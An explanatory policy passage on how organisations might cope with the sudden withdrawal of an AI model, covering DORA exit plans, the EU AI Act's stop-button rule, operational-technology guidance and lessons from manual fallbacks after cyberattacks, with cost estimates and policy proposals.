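The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for an important function must have a plan for leaving that service and must test the plan. The plan must identify alternatives, and the firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its customers. These duties cover an outside provider's AI model if a firm uses it for an important function.

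An exit plan helps most when the firm has time to carry it out. Under DORA, contracts for important services must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service going while the customer moves. A supplier that has just received an emergency order cannot keep the service going. An exit plan that assumes six months' notice would therefore not have helped a bank in the events of June 2026. The bank would have needed its separate plan for sudden failures to cover AI. DORA requires those plans too, and firms must test them at least once a year.

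DORA also sets out the clearest duty to consider the harm a shutdown would cause. European regulators oversee the technology suppliers that matter most to the financial system. If one of these suppliers ignores a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of its services. The authorities must first consider whether the suspension would endanger those firms' ability to keep operating. The first list of such suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The duty is a good template for a shutdown law, but it does not yet protect people from the sudden loss of an AI model.

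The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea on a smaller scale. As the ThoughtSpot executive writes, its rules for the most capable general-purpose models contain no red button, but its rules for high-risk AI, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, will require one. The person in charge must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. For a pump controller, that might mean leaving the valves where they are until a person takes over. Unlike a minister under NC12, an engineer who designs such a button has to consider what stopping the system would do.

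The main official advice for factories, power grids and waterworks is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published with several partners in December 2025. It warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and advises keeping a person in charge and designing systems so that an AI failure does not stop critical work. The advice carries no penalties. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published similar guidance on severe cyberattacks in October 2026. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the guidance covers how to get back to "minimum viable operations", the least an organisation must do to keep functioning, before rebuilding the rest.

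The best evidence that manual fallbacks work comes from attacks on ordinary computer systems. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks without normal automation for months. They could do this because they still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them.

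Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, also switched to manual work when ransomware locked its computers in March 2019. Many of its plants kept running, but the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars, partly because some plants could make far less by hand.

Hospitals have had more trouble. A manual procedure can keep a service running but still be too slow for some of the people who need it. In 2024, criminals locked the files of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, and the attack delayed 11,000 appointments. Staff went back to paper and sent urgent samples elsewhere, but they could process far fewer than usual. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

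None of these organisations had lost an AI model, and all of them were using systems that people had once managed without. Nobody has shown that staff could take over work that AI had done from the start. There is also little evidence yet on whether the exit plans that DORA requires would work in a sudden withdrawal.

The cost of a fallback depends mainly on its type. If twelve control-room operators each spend four hours a month running the plant by hand, that takes 576 hours a year, or about a third of one full-time job. Keeping a second supplier's AI model ready costs more, because someone has to retest it whenever either model changes. Keeping enough staff to do all the work by hand every day would cancel most of the savings that led the organisation to buy AI.

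Recent cyberattacks give some idea of how much a fallback might save an organisation. The attack on Redcar's council cost £10.4 million, MPs heard in June, and the one on Jaguar Land Rover cost between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. If a council expects a loss like Redcar's once in a hundred years, and a fallback would halve it, the fallback is worth about £52,000 a year. That would easily pay for the operators' practice, but not for a second team.

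One MP instead proposed an amendment to stop any company that manages other organisations' computer systems from serving so many customers in one sector that its failure would seriously disrupt the country. A company that already had too many would have had to drop some. This would have kept a single shutdown from reaching a whole sector, but some hospitals or food distributors would have had to leave a supplier they were happy with, and those that stayed would still have needed a fallback.

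Another suggestion is to buy British technology. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective kill switch over Britain's infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 supports it. A British model would protect customers from an order made in Washington, but not from one made in London or from a dangerous fault in the model itself.
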